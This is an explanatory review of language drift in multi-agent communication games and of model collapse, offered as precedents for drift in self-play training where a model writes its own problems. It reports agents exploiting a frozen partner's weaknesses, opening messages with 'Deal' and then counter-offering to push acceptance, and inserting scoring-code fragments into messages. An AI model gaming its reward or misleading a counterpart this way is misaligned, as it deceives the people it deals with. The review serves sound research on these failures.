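# Language drift and model collapse as precedents for drift in self-play training of language models

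## Background: language games, recursive training and self-play

Self-play training improves a language model by having it write its own practice problems. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a problem. Another copy, the solver, answers it, and a training algorithm adjusts both according to the result. The method's main attraction is that it needs no human-written problems. However, no person chooses what the model practises on, and over many rounds the problems can become repetitive, ambiguous or pointless, an unwanted change called self-play drift.

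Researchers had seen similar failures twice before. In the late 2010s, groups working on dialogue trained pairs of agents to complete tasks by talking to each other, and the agents' messages moved away from the English they had started with, a failure called language drift. Later, researchers studying generative models trained each new model on the output of the last and saw the models degrade, beginning with the loss of rare cases. This is called model collapse, and the best-known account of it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have proposed explanations and remedies for both failures, but it is not obvious which of them apply to a model that writes its own problems.

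### Policies, rewards and distances

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, and the logarithm of that product is the text's log-likelihood. Supervised training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-likelihood of a given set of texts or, as papers usually put it, to lower their negative log-likelihood. The model learns to imitate these texts whether or not they are useful.

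Reinforcement learning works from a score instead of an example. The model now serves as a policy, π(y | x), which is a probability for each possible output y given an input x. The policy produces an output, something assigns that output a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the policy-gradient family of methods to one line, which in simplified notation reads:

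change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient ∇ log π gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. Ψ measures how good y was, so a positive Ψ raises the probability of y and a negative one lowers it. In REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, Ψ is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward in the batch. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy. The line also describes supervised training if Ψ is always 1 and y comes from a dataset rather than from the model.

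Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm popular for reasoning tasks, gets its baseline from a group of answers to the same problem. For answer i with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

and this "advantage" takes the place of Ψ. Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only one answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward gives the solver nothing to learn from. Problems that are far too easy or far too hard are therefore wasted, which is one reason self-play systems try to keep difficulty near the limit of what the solver can do. GRPO also clips its updates, so that one batch cannot move the policy very far.

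Two further quantities describe distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. Entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), measures how spread out a single distribution is. If a model starts out choosing "cat" and "dog" equally often, and after training chooses "cat" nine times in ten and "dog" otherwise, its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 (using natural logarithms), and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.37.

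Many training schemes subtract a multiple of KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward, where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) describes the purpose of this term as avoiding policy drift. The frozen copy is an example of an anchor, meaning anything from outside the training loop that limits drift. A policy that always produces one particular text has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(text), which is 0.69 if the frozen copy gives the text a probability of one half and 6.9 if it gives one in a thousand. The penalty is therefore large for strange output and much smaller for monotonous but ordinary output. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards problems with checkable answers, and that many such set-ups switch them off.

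### The sender and the receiver

Work on language drift mostly uses cooperative games between two agents. The simplest is the referential game, which *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. In the version used in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), a sender and a receiver look at the same two images. Only the sender knows which image is the target, and it sends a single symbol. The receiver uses the symbol to guess the target. Both get a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

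Suppose the images show a cat and a dog, the target is the cat, and the sender can use the words "cat" and "dog". If the sender sends "cat" and the receiver picks the cat, both score 1. They also score 1 if the sender uses "dog" for cats and the receiver has come to read it that way, so the payoff is the same under English and the swapped code. Once the two agents have adjusted to each other in this way, which is a simple case of co-adaptation, they win every round together, but a person who joined the game and used the words in their English sense would lose every round.

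The training loop runs as follows:

scenario → sender → message → receiver → action → shared reward → update

The loop generates messages. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) defines the game as a set of observations, a set of messages, a set of actions and a reward R(o, a). The reward depends on the observation o and the action a but not on the message, so the wording affects the score only through the action the receiver takes.

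Training updates the sender and usually the receiver too. Ordinary gradients cannot pass back through a discrete choice of word, so researchers use REINFORCE or a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. The agents first learn to produce and read human language through supervised training on a corpus. After that, only the scenarios need to come from outside, unless the experimenter adds an anchor. For example, in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) first train the speaker on image captions, then compare a listener that learns alongside it with one that stays fixed.

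### The model and its predecessor

Recursive training has no partner and no task. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) sets out the strictest version. A real dataset D₀ trains model 1. Model 1 generates a dataset D₁, which alone trains model 2; model 2 generates D₂, and so on, with the same fitting method at each step:

real data → model 1 → synthetic data → model 2 → synthetic data → model 3 → …

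The loop generates training data, which for a language model means sentences, and nobody scores it. Each new model learns by supervised training to imitate its predecessor's output, including its errors and omissions. A rare case that happens to be missing from one generation's sample is therefore missing from everything the next model learns from. Each round produces either a new model or a further fine-tuned one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) counts repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model as the same "self-consuming" loop, which brings the setting closer to how developers work with language models today.

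Recursive training set-ups differ most in the outside data they use. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes three set-ups, in which later models train on synthetic data alone; on the original real data and all the synthetic data made so far; or on the real data and some synthetic data from the latest model. Definitions of "collapse" also vary. *Context Collapse* (2026) discusses definitions from a list of eight that Schaeffer and colleagues compiled. Under one, any increase in error relative to training on real data counts as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. The same result can therefore count as collapse in one paper but not in another.

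### The proposer and the solver

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey, define self-play as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. The proposer-solver loop is the form that generates tasks. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, give a precise description of one such loop, built around predicting what a short computer program will print:

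proposer → problem → execution → gate → solver → answer → rewards → update of both roles

For example, the proposer writes a Python function that reverses a string, together with the input "abc". The Python interpreter runs the function and records "cba" as the true output. The problem must then pass a gate to enter the pool of training data. The strict gate in this system admits a program only if it runs without error and gives the same output on two separate runs, which excludes a function that prints the exact time because its output changes. The string reverser passes, so the solver is given the function and the input and has to predict the output, "cba".

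The loop thus generates both problems and answers, and scores them differently. A verifier, here the interpreter, can check the solver's answer against the correct one. Alternatively, the solver can earn a self-consistency reward. The model answers the same problem n times, and an answer that matches k of those attempts, including itself, earns k/n, whether or not it is correct. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's performance. In this system it rises as the solver's success rate falls, and other systems use other formulas.

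GRPO then updates both roles. Pu and colleagues implement them as a single model with two prompts, one for generating problems and one for answering them, so every update to one role also alters the other, which is not the case for a sender and receiver with separate parameters.

Once the loop is running, very little enters from outside, and no new human-written problems are added. The base model brings what it learned from human text in pretraining, the prompts describe the kind of problem wanted, and the interpreter returns true outputs. Self-play differs from the usual practice in reinforcement learning for language models, where, as Lambert explains, inputs come from a fixed dataset and the model's output does not determine the next input. Because the proposer's outputs become the solver's inputs in self-play, a fault in the proposer can introduce faults into the solver's training data.

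Self-play resembles a language game in that one trained model's reward depends on another's behaviour, and the two can succeed together in ways that help nobody else. It also resembles recursive training, since a model learns from material that a model produced, but this resemblance is weaker than it looks. In self-play, a reward determines which outputs become more likely, and neither the solver nor the proposer is trained to imitate the proposer's earlier problems. Explanations of collapse that depend on repeated copying therefore can't be applied to self-play without a further argument.

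### Telling drift from progress

Measurement is the hardest obstacle to the comparison. Drift in a language game is departure from a fixed standard, such as English, which does not change during a training run. Lu and colleagues make the standard exact in a toy game whose objects have five properties with five possible values each. A fixed language assigns one word to each of the 25 values. They can then compute a language score, the share of the sender's words that match the fixed language, and a separate task score, the share of properties that the receiver recovers. Measures of drift from real English are rougher. A common one is the negative log-likelihood of the messages under the pretrained model, which rises as the messages become less like the model's training text.

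Some change is desirable in a language game. A speaker that has learned the task should mention whatever distinguishes the target image from the other one, which an ordinary caption may leave out. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore separate what to say from how to say it. Reward should change the content but not the grammar, the meanings of words or the way a human would understand the sentence. Recursive training is simpler because the model is meant to reproduce the original data, so any systematic departure from it is a loss.

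A proposer has no equivalent standard, because it is supposed to change its problems. Suppose it begins with "What is 17 + 25?" A hundred rounds later, it might ask for the sum of the first forty odd numbers, which is harder and rewards an insight about square numbers. It might instead ask repeatedly for sums of two twelve-digit numbers, or ask how long a train takes to reach the next town without giving the train's speed. Only the odd-number question is the intended change, but the KL divergence from the original proposer could be large in all three cases. The solver may well fail at all three too, so a falling success rate does not distinguish a hard problem from one with no answer.

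Self-play drift therefore has several parts that need separate tests. Entropy or a count of distinct problem types measures variety and can show that the proposer has settled on long additions, but varied nonsense would also score well. Checking validity, meaning that a problem is well posed and has a determinate answer, requires something like an interpreter or a proof checker, which many subjects lack. Chen and colleagues treat the narrowing of the proposer's range as a failure distinct from model collapse. The distinction matters because a proposer could confine itself to one kind of problem while the model's ordinary writing remained as varied as before.

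Relevance is harder to test than either. A loop can produce problems that are varied, valid and suitably difficult but still train a skill that nobody wants. Chen and colleagues call this frame lock-in, "the well-posed wrong question", and argue that detecting it requires a perspective outside the loop's own criteria. In practice, that means using a benchmark created outside the loop or having a person judge which problems are worth solving.

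The same difficulty affects the remedies. Many of those developed for language drift and model collapse keep a model close to where it began, through a KL penalty, a frozen partner or a steady supply of the original data. A sender or a recursively trained model loses little from this, because most of what its designers want to preserve is there at the start. But a penalty for leaving the starting distribution would discourage a proposer from writing the odd-number question as well as the impossible train problem. For self-play, the questions are which of the earlier diagnoses still apply when the problems are meant to change, and which of the remedies can limit unwanted change without also stopping progress.

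## Facebook's negotiation agents of 2017

The best-known case of language drift comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which Facebook's AI research laboratory trained language models to negotiate in English, first by imitating people and then by playing a bargaining game for points. When two models learned from each other at the same time, their messages moved away from human English. The researchers limited the drift by holding one model fixed and regularly returning to training on human examples. The resulting agent easily beat the fixed model but gained much less against people.

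### The game and the reward

Two agents see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to agree how to divide them. Each agent has its own point values for the items, hidden from the other, and the whole collection is always worth 10 points to each. The values never allow both agents to score 10. The agents take turns writing messages until one of them ends the conversation, and each then separately records who it thinks gets what. If the two records match, each agent scores the value of its own share; otherwise both score zero. After ten turns the agents may give up, in which case both also score zero.

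In one game, a person and the model had to divide a book, a hat and three balls. The book was worth 3 points to the person, the hat 1 and each ball 2. For the model, the book was worth 6 points, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The model proposed taking the book and the hat and rejected a counter-offer. It ended up with both items, for 10 points, and the person got the three balls, for 6.

Supervised training came first. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and trained a small recurrent network (a design that reads text one word at a time) to predict both speakers' words and the final split. This model wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. The researchers then trained it further with REINFORCE, using the negotiation score as the reward. In simplified notation, the update weights the word at position t by

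γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score, μ is the running average of earlier scores and T is the length of the dialogue. Setting γ to 0.95 makes later words count for more. If the agent scores 8 when the average is 6, its last word gets a weight of 2 and a word ten places earlier about 1.2. Every word the agent wrote in a profitable negotiation therefore becomes more likely, including words that contributed nothing to the profit.

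### When both agents learned

Lewis and colleagues report that updating both agents led to divergence from human language, but they give no measurements or examples. The famous example appeared a few days later in an article in *The Atlantic*, which Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) reproduces. In the transcript, two agents called Bob and Alice have six lines each. Alice's lines all resemble "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated several more times. Bob's are variations on "i i can i i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. A spokesperson for the laboratory told the article's author that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal. This is possible because, as in a referential game, the wording affects the score only through the outcome.

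Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that in some initial experiments the researchers rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, not for using good English. After thousands of conversations with each other, he said, the agents were using words in ways that people would not. His colleague Dhruv Batra compared the result to a shorthand in which saying "the" five times means wanting five copies of an item.

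It is less clear whether this transcript contains a working shorthand. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates Bob's line as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The number of i's does vary from line to line, as a counting code would require, but the published transcript includes neither the items nor the outcome, so readers can't check the translation. Alice's lines hardly vary. In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, the linguist Mark Liberman compared the text to what Google Translate produced at the time when people fed it nonsense. On that view, some of the repetition is what neural text generators produce on input unlike their training data. Kahn also describes the private language as the most efficient way for the bots to negotiate, but the published reward contains no bonus for brevity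 and Alice's lines are not brief. Lewis's simpler explanation is that nothing in the reward favoured English, so training did not preserve it.

Facebook itself disclosed the divergence when it announced the research on 14 June 2017. According to a timeline by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, the technology site Co.Design published an article about the agents' language on 14 July, and several outlets reported between 30 July and 1 August that Facebook had shut its AI down. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including an Australian broadcaster's reference to an "artificial intelligence emergency".

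The story is partly true, because the researchers did stop some experiments. They wanted bots that could talk to people, and these bots could not, so they changed the training and continued. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis told Snopes. Co.Design's writer agreed, telling BOOM that he understood Facebook to have reprogrammed the bots. The Register attributed the episode to a software bug that the researchers had found and fixed, but Lewis describes an omission in the reward.

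### Agents that start with no language

Batra also co-authored a second paper that June, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), which helps explain why reward alone doesn't keep a pair of agents using English. The researchers gave two agents only symbols without meanings. One agent, the answerer, sees an object, such as a green dotted square. The other, the questioner, cannot see it but has to name two of its three attributes, such as its colour and style. The questioner sends a symbol and the answerer replies with one, and they repeat this once before the questioner guesses. Both get the same reward. Each attribute has four possible values, for 64 objects in all, and the researchers kept a fifth of them out of training as a test.

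The agents reached 100% on the training objects in all three versions of the game, but with very different codes. When each had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a memorised pair of symbols for each object. With this code, the agents got both attributes of new objects right only 25.6% of the time. The researchers then cut the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, exactly enough for one word per attribute and one per value. The meaning of an answer symbol still depended on the question and the round, and accuracy on new objects was 38.5%.

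Accuracy rose to 74.4% only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner then used one symbol for each attribute, and the answerer's replies kept the same meaning in both rounds. The test set held only about 13 objects, so the percentages are rough. Even so, three codes of very different quality all earned full reward in training. Two bargaining agents could likewise reach a deal in many codes besides English, so something other than the score has to keep them using English.

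### Two anchors

In their final training runs, Lewis and colleagues anchored the agent's language to human dialogue in two ways. First, they trained only one agent, which practised against a copy of the supervised model whose parameters never changed. An invented code is useless with such a partner unless the partner already happens to respond to it in the right way. Second, they made one supervised update on the human data after every four reinforcement updates, which pulls the agent's wording back towards human wording whether or not the wording affects the score.

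The researchers used both anchors together and published no run with only one, so their results do not show how much each contributed. Later researchers tested the mixture of supervised and reward training in a translation game, and tested a fixed listener in a game of describing pictures.

Lewis and colleagues measured the remaining drift by computing the model's perplexity on messages that people had written. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per word, and a perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five words. Perplexity on the test set rose from 5.47 before reinforcement learning to 5.86 after, so the typical probability the model gave to the next word in a human message fell by about 7%. This change is small, but perplexity on human messages doesn't measure how closely the model's own messages resemble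 them. An agent could still predict human English well while sending only a few odd phrases.

The researchers caution that the divergence does not necessarily mean worse language, since it may reflect different decisions about what to say. Another of their results supports this. They tested a planning method called rollouts, in which the agent samples ten candidate messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the candidate with the best expected score. Rollouts do not change the model's parameters, but when the researchers added them to the supervised model, the average rank it gave the message a person had actually sent, among 2,083 human messages, fell from about 522nd to 844th. Every candidate came from a model trained only to imitate people, so the change must lie mainly in which message the agent chose. Reinforcement learning without rollouts left the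 average rank almost unchanged, at about 518th.

### Scores against the partner and against people

The researchers tested each agent against the supervised model and against people, who believed they were negotiating with other people. In the scores below, a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Agent | Score against supervised model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
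| Supervised only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning took the agent from scoring about even with the supervised model to clearly beating it. Against people, however, its average score fell from 4.7 to 4.3. Its average in completed deals rose slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4, but it completed fewer of them. Lewis and colleagues conclude that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform supervised ones in negotiations with people. This is true of scores in completed deals and of the margin between agent and human. When failed negotiations are included, only the agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning had a higher average score than the supervised model.

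The goal-driven agents did better against the frozen partner than against people, mainly because the partner gave in more easily. Lewis and colleagues found that the agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the supervised model than on humans. People often chose to walk away with nothing rather than yield to a stubborn opponent, and the simulated partner did not reproduce this behavior. The agent had learned its partner's weaknesses as well as how to bargain. The partner never changed, so this was not co-adaptation, but it has a similar practical result in that the training score overstates how well the agent will do with anyone else. A proposer whose reward depends on one particular solver could have the same problem.

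Drift in meaning also persisted in a mild form. The agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts sometimes opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human data, these phrases usually come at the end of a negotiation, and the partner rarely argues further. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned this association and used the phrases to get its offer accepted. The words are ordinary English, so a perplexity score would barely reflect the problem.

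### Later negotiation experiments

Later work with larger language models suggests that one side does not always have to stay frozen. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 play a version of the same game against itself and fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. They repeated this for ten rounds, with the updated model on both sides and no human negotiations in the training data. The model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, and its messages remained usable English.

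The improvement came almost entirely from reaching more deals, up from 13.3% to 76.5% of games with people. The untrained model had often broken the rules or invented items, so large gains were easy to make. Among completed deals, scores kept rising over the rounds when the model played itself but not when it played people. Its vocabulary also shrank. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, or that stronger language models resist drift better, but their experiment does not separate these explanations.

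Researchers still use frozen partners. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 models as sellers against two frozen GPT buyers, with a KL penalty, and tested them on two buyers not used in training. At the standard learning rate, the two largest sellers gained 0.063 and 0.078 on a scale from −0.3 to 1, so training against a fixed partner can transfer to others.

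The smallest seller, trained at ten times that rate, gained 0.050 on average, but mostly against the buyer from the GPT family. It scored 0.175 higher against that buyer than against the other, a Claude model, while the gap for other versions of the same seller was at most 0.079. Fragments of code meant for the scoring program appeared in 91.6% of its messages, and more than half of its messages began with "I appreciate". The frozen buyers and the KL penalty were in place throughout. Tabacof and Joglekar had only one test buyer from each family and a single training run, so they cannot say whether the family resemblance caused the gap, but the average score alone would not have revealed it.

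## The French-English-German translation game

The negotiation experiments could not measure exactly how far the agents' English had drifted, because a bargaining agent has no single correct sentence to send. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game that supplies one. Agent A translates a French sentence into English. Agent B reads A's English, but not the French, and translates it into German. The reward depends only on the German. The researchers have a human English translation of every French sentence, which they keep out of training and compare with A's messages.

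The experiment uses BLEU, a standard machine translation score that runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in a human reference. French-German BLEU measures how well the two agents do their task, and a fall in French-English BLEU during training measures drift. BLEU is imperfect because a good paraphrase, such as "a large feline" for "a lion", also scores low, but errors in grammar and meaning both lower the score.

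### The agents and the reward

Both agents are small recurrent networks. Before the game, they learn to translate separately, using translated TED talks. The game uses Multi30k, a set of 30,000 images with captions in French, English and German, so the agents also have to adapt from talks to captions.

During the game, B learns by ordinary supervised training, with A's message as the input and the human German as the target. A learns by REINFORCE, and its reward is the log-likelihood that B gives to the human German:

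R = log p_B(German | message)

A message earns −4.6 if it leads B to give the correct German translation a probability of one in a hundred, and −9.2 if the probability is one in ten thousand. As in the negotiation game, the reward does not require the messages to be in English, and because B keeps training, the two agents can adapt to each other.

Lee and colleagues then added two terms to A's reward:

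R = log p_B(German | message) + β_LM log p_LM(message) + β_G log p_G(image | message)

The fluency term, p_LM, comes from a language model trained on English text and is high when the message is plausible English. The grounding term, p_G, comes from a model trained to match images with captions and is high when the message fits the image that the French sentence describes. The weights β_LM and β_G set how much each term counts. A never sees the image, so the image affects A only through its reward.

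### Drift and partial repair

The scores below are averages over three runs for every version in which A received a reward. WikiText103 is a general English corpus, and MS COCO is a collection of image captions.

| Training | French-English BLEU | French-German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| A frozen, B trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
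| German reward and fluency (WikiText103) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| All three terms (WikiText103) | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| German reward and fluency (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| All three terms (MS COCO) | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the German reward alone, the pair's German improved by 8 BLEU points while A's English lost more than half its score. Most of the German improvement did not depend on this loss. When the researchers froze A so that its English could not change, German BLEU still rose to 22.37, about three-quarters of the full gain. Training A as well raised German by another two points and lowered A's English by nearly fifteen.

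The fluency term recovered about 9 of those points, and grounding added 2 more. The gain from grounding is about as large as the variation between runs, although it was significant in a paired test on individual sentences. The choice of English corpus mattered at least as much as grounding. Without grounding, a language model trained on captions kept A's English closer to the reference than the WikiText103 model did with grounding.

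Both added terms also improved the German translations. The code that A and B arrived at on their own worked less well than something close to English, so doing the task well in this game did not require drift. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints narrow the possible languages to a more stable range.

All these figures come from runs that limited A's messages to the number of words in the French sentence, so the drop to 12.38 is not a result of excessive length. Without the limit, A's messages became far too long, because A gained nothing by producing the symbol that ends a sentence and tended to repeat the same word instead. Lee and colleagues note that repetition may help communication, but they imposed the limit because repetition lowers BLEU and obscures other changes.

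### Why fluency does not preserve meaning

The fluency term depends on the message but not on the French sentence. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". It would earn a high fluency score for "democracy is a political system", which is good English but unrelated. The German reward favours messages that carry the right information, but the information only has to be in a form that B can decode. A fluent sentence in which some words have a private meaning could therefore satisfy both terms.

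The grounding model closes part of this gap. It was trained on human captions before the game and does not adapt to A, so A's messages score high only if their words keep roughly their human meanings.

The pattern of recovered words fits this explanation. Lee and colleagues calculated how often A reproduced the words in the English references. Adding fluency to the German reward raised the figure for "to" from 22% to 55% and for determiners such as "the" from 57% to 72%. Nouns rose only from 38% to 39% and verbs from 17% to 18%, while adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. When grounding was also added, the figures were 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives. In one example, where the caption described an old man in a black jacket, the agent trained for fluency left out "black" and the grounded agent kept it.

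The clearest case of semantic drift came from an agent trained with only the German reward. It used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child". Its message for a child sitting on a rock began "a punk sitting sitting on on", and B's translation correctly used the German word for child. Nothing in the training data links "punk" with children, so the agents must have developed this usage during the game. The researchers found no such substitutions with the fully constrained agent.

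Drift also made the unconstrained agent's individual messages more repetitive, even as its total vocabulary grew. Across the Multi30k development set, the agent used 3,197 distinct words, up from 2,867 before the game, but the number of distinct words per sentence fell from 12.0 to 9.2. The total alone would misleadingly suggest greater variety. A count of distinct words or topics across a proposer's problems could be misleading in the same way.

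### Seeded Iterated Learning

Grounding needs images, which most tasks do not have. In their 2020 paper on the same game, Lu and colleagues proposed Seeded Iterated Learning (SIL), which adds nothing to the reward and uses no human English after pretraining. It adapts iterated learning, a chain in which each learner learns from the output of the one before, which researchers had used to study how human languages acquire structure. The algorithm has six steps:

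1. Copy both agents. The originals are the students and the copies are the teachers.
2. Train the two teachers together on the German reward for k₁ steps.
3. Have teacher A translate French sentences from the training set, choosing the most probable word each time.
4. Train student A to imitate these translations for k₂ steps.
5. Hold student A fixed and train student B on the German task for k₂′ steps, so that it adjusts to A's new messages.
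6. Go back to step 1 with the updated students.

In the translation game, k₁ was 4,000, k₂ was 200 and k₂′ was 300. Student A never trains on the reward, which affects it only through the sentences that the teacher writes. The teachers can begin to drift during their 4,000 steps, but the procedure then replaces them with fresh copies of the students.

The short imitation phase is meant to act as a filter. In 200 steps the student cannot memorise everything the teacher does, so it should learn the patterns that recur across many sentences and miss many of the odd ones. Consistent with this, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's in most rounds.

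Lu and colleagues also tested this explanation in their toy game of objects with five properties, where the results were less clear. If short imitation filters out drift, very long imitation should let it through. It did when the student copied the teacher's full probability distribution, but not when it copied only the teacher's most probable words. Choosing the most probable word may itself remove many of the teacher's oddities. Results in the toy game were best at intermediate values of k₁. With short teacher training, imitation kept interrupting task learning, and with long training, the teacher had already drifted before the student copied it.

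The first student starts from a pretrained model, called the "seed", and each later student continues from the previous one. Lu and colleagues also tried starting every student from the seed, but the German score soon stopped improving.

Lu and colleagues report that plain training raised German BLEU by 11.32 points and lowered English BLEU by 10.2, while SIL raised German by 12.6 and kept English at its original level. In their appendix, which records each run at its best German score, English BLEU fell further under plain training, by 14.9 points. The table below uses the appendix figures. Image retrieval is the share of messages from which a separate model picks the right image out of twenty. In supervised self-play (S2P), the agents train on the task and on human translations at the same time, and α is the weight on the human translations.

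| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood of English | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Plain | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Plain, length limit | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| S2P, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| S2P, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| S2P, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
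| SIL | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

The length limit reduced the loss of English BLEU from 14.9 points to 6.0 and restored most of the image retrieval, but hardly improved the log-likelihood. Much of the BLEU loss therefore came from padding, often rows of full stops, but the sentences remained unlike English even with the limit. Lee and colleagues had found a loss of nearly 15 points with a length limit. They trained A by REINFORCE, whereas Lu and colleagues used the smoother Gumbel-softmax method and a much lower learning rate, so the amount of drift depends on the training method and settings as well as the reward.

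SIL preserved A's English but did little to improve its meaning. Image retrieval performance stayed level, and the English was already weak before SIL. For a sentence about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the pretrained agent wrote "a man named after a rock man" and the SIL agent wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare translations. When the raters could see the French, they preferred SIL to plain training in 88% of comparisons, but they made too few comparisons to tell whether SIL or S2P was better.

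When Lu and colleagues switched from SIL to plain training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score began to fall sharply each time, while the German score kept rising. SIL had repeatedly removed drift without making the agents less likely to drift later. If the same holds for a proposer, a period of training without drift is not a reason to remove an anchor.

### Supervision and self-play

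S2P keeps human data in the training loop. In the version that Lu and colleagues tested, the quantity to minimise at each step is

loss = task loss + α × loss on human translations

This is the same kind of anchor as the supervised updates in Facebook's negotiation experiment. The table shows a trade-off between English and German. At α = 0.1, S2P nearly matched SIL's German but lost about 10 points in English. At α = 5, its English was the best of any method, but its German was 3.6 points below SIL's. At α = 1, it matched SIL's English and fell only 0.9 points short in German, so a well-chosen weight removed most of SIL's advantage.

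The name comes from Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*. They wanted to train a listener to understand a given language with as few human examples as possible, and asked whether the examples should come before or after self-play. In one of their two games, the listener reconstructs an object from a list of words, and in the other it uses an English caption to pick one image out of ten.

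Starting with the human examples worked better in both games. Lowe and colleagues explain why with a simplified game of ten words and ten meanings, in which the human examples cover only four words. Agents that begin with the examples learn those four words, then assign the remaining words to the remaining meanings through self-play. Agents that begin with self-play invent a complete code, and later training on the examples corrects only the four words they cover. For instance, if the invented code uses "red" for blue objects and the examples then teach that "blue" means blue, the agents have two words for blue and the code no longer works.

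In the image game, training on human examples and then switching once to self-play did much worse than alternating between the two. Each block of self-play usually made the listener worse at the target language, but the next block of examples more than made up for the loss. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, though Lowe and colleagues warn that the differences between the alternating schedules were small and might not hold elsewhere. They also trained 50 separate speaker-listener pairs and distilled them into one listener, which did better than a single pair. The pairs had developed different habits, so a listener that learns from all of them is less likely to adopt the habits of any one.

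### Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning

Longer runs revealed a weakness in each method. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that S2P's English score suddenly and reproducibly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A higher α delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

Lu and colleagues compared the gradients of the two parts of the S2P loss, the directions in which each would move A's parameters. The two directions were unrelated on average at first, but began to oppose each other at about the time the English collapsed. One possible reason is that the human translations came from talks while the task used captions, so as A got better at captions, training on the human data increasingly worked against that improvement. The researchers say they do not know exactly how conflicting gradients would cause the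 drift. If their explanation is right, a fixed set of human problems could become less effective at limiting a proposer's drift as the proposer's own problems move further from them.

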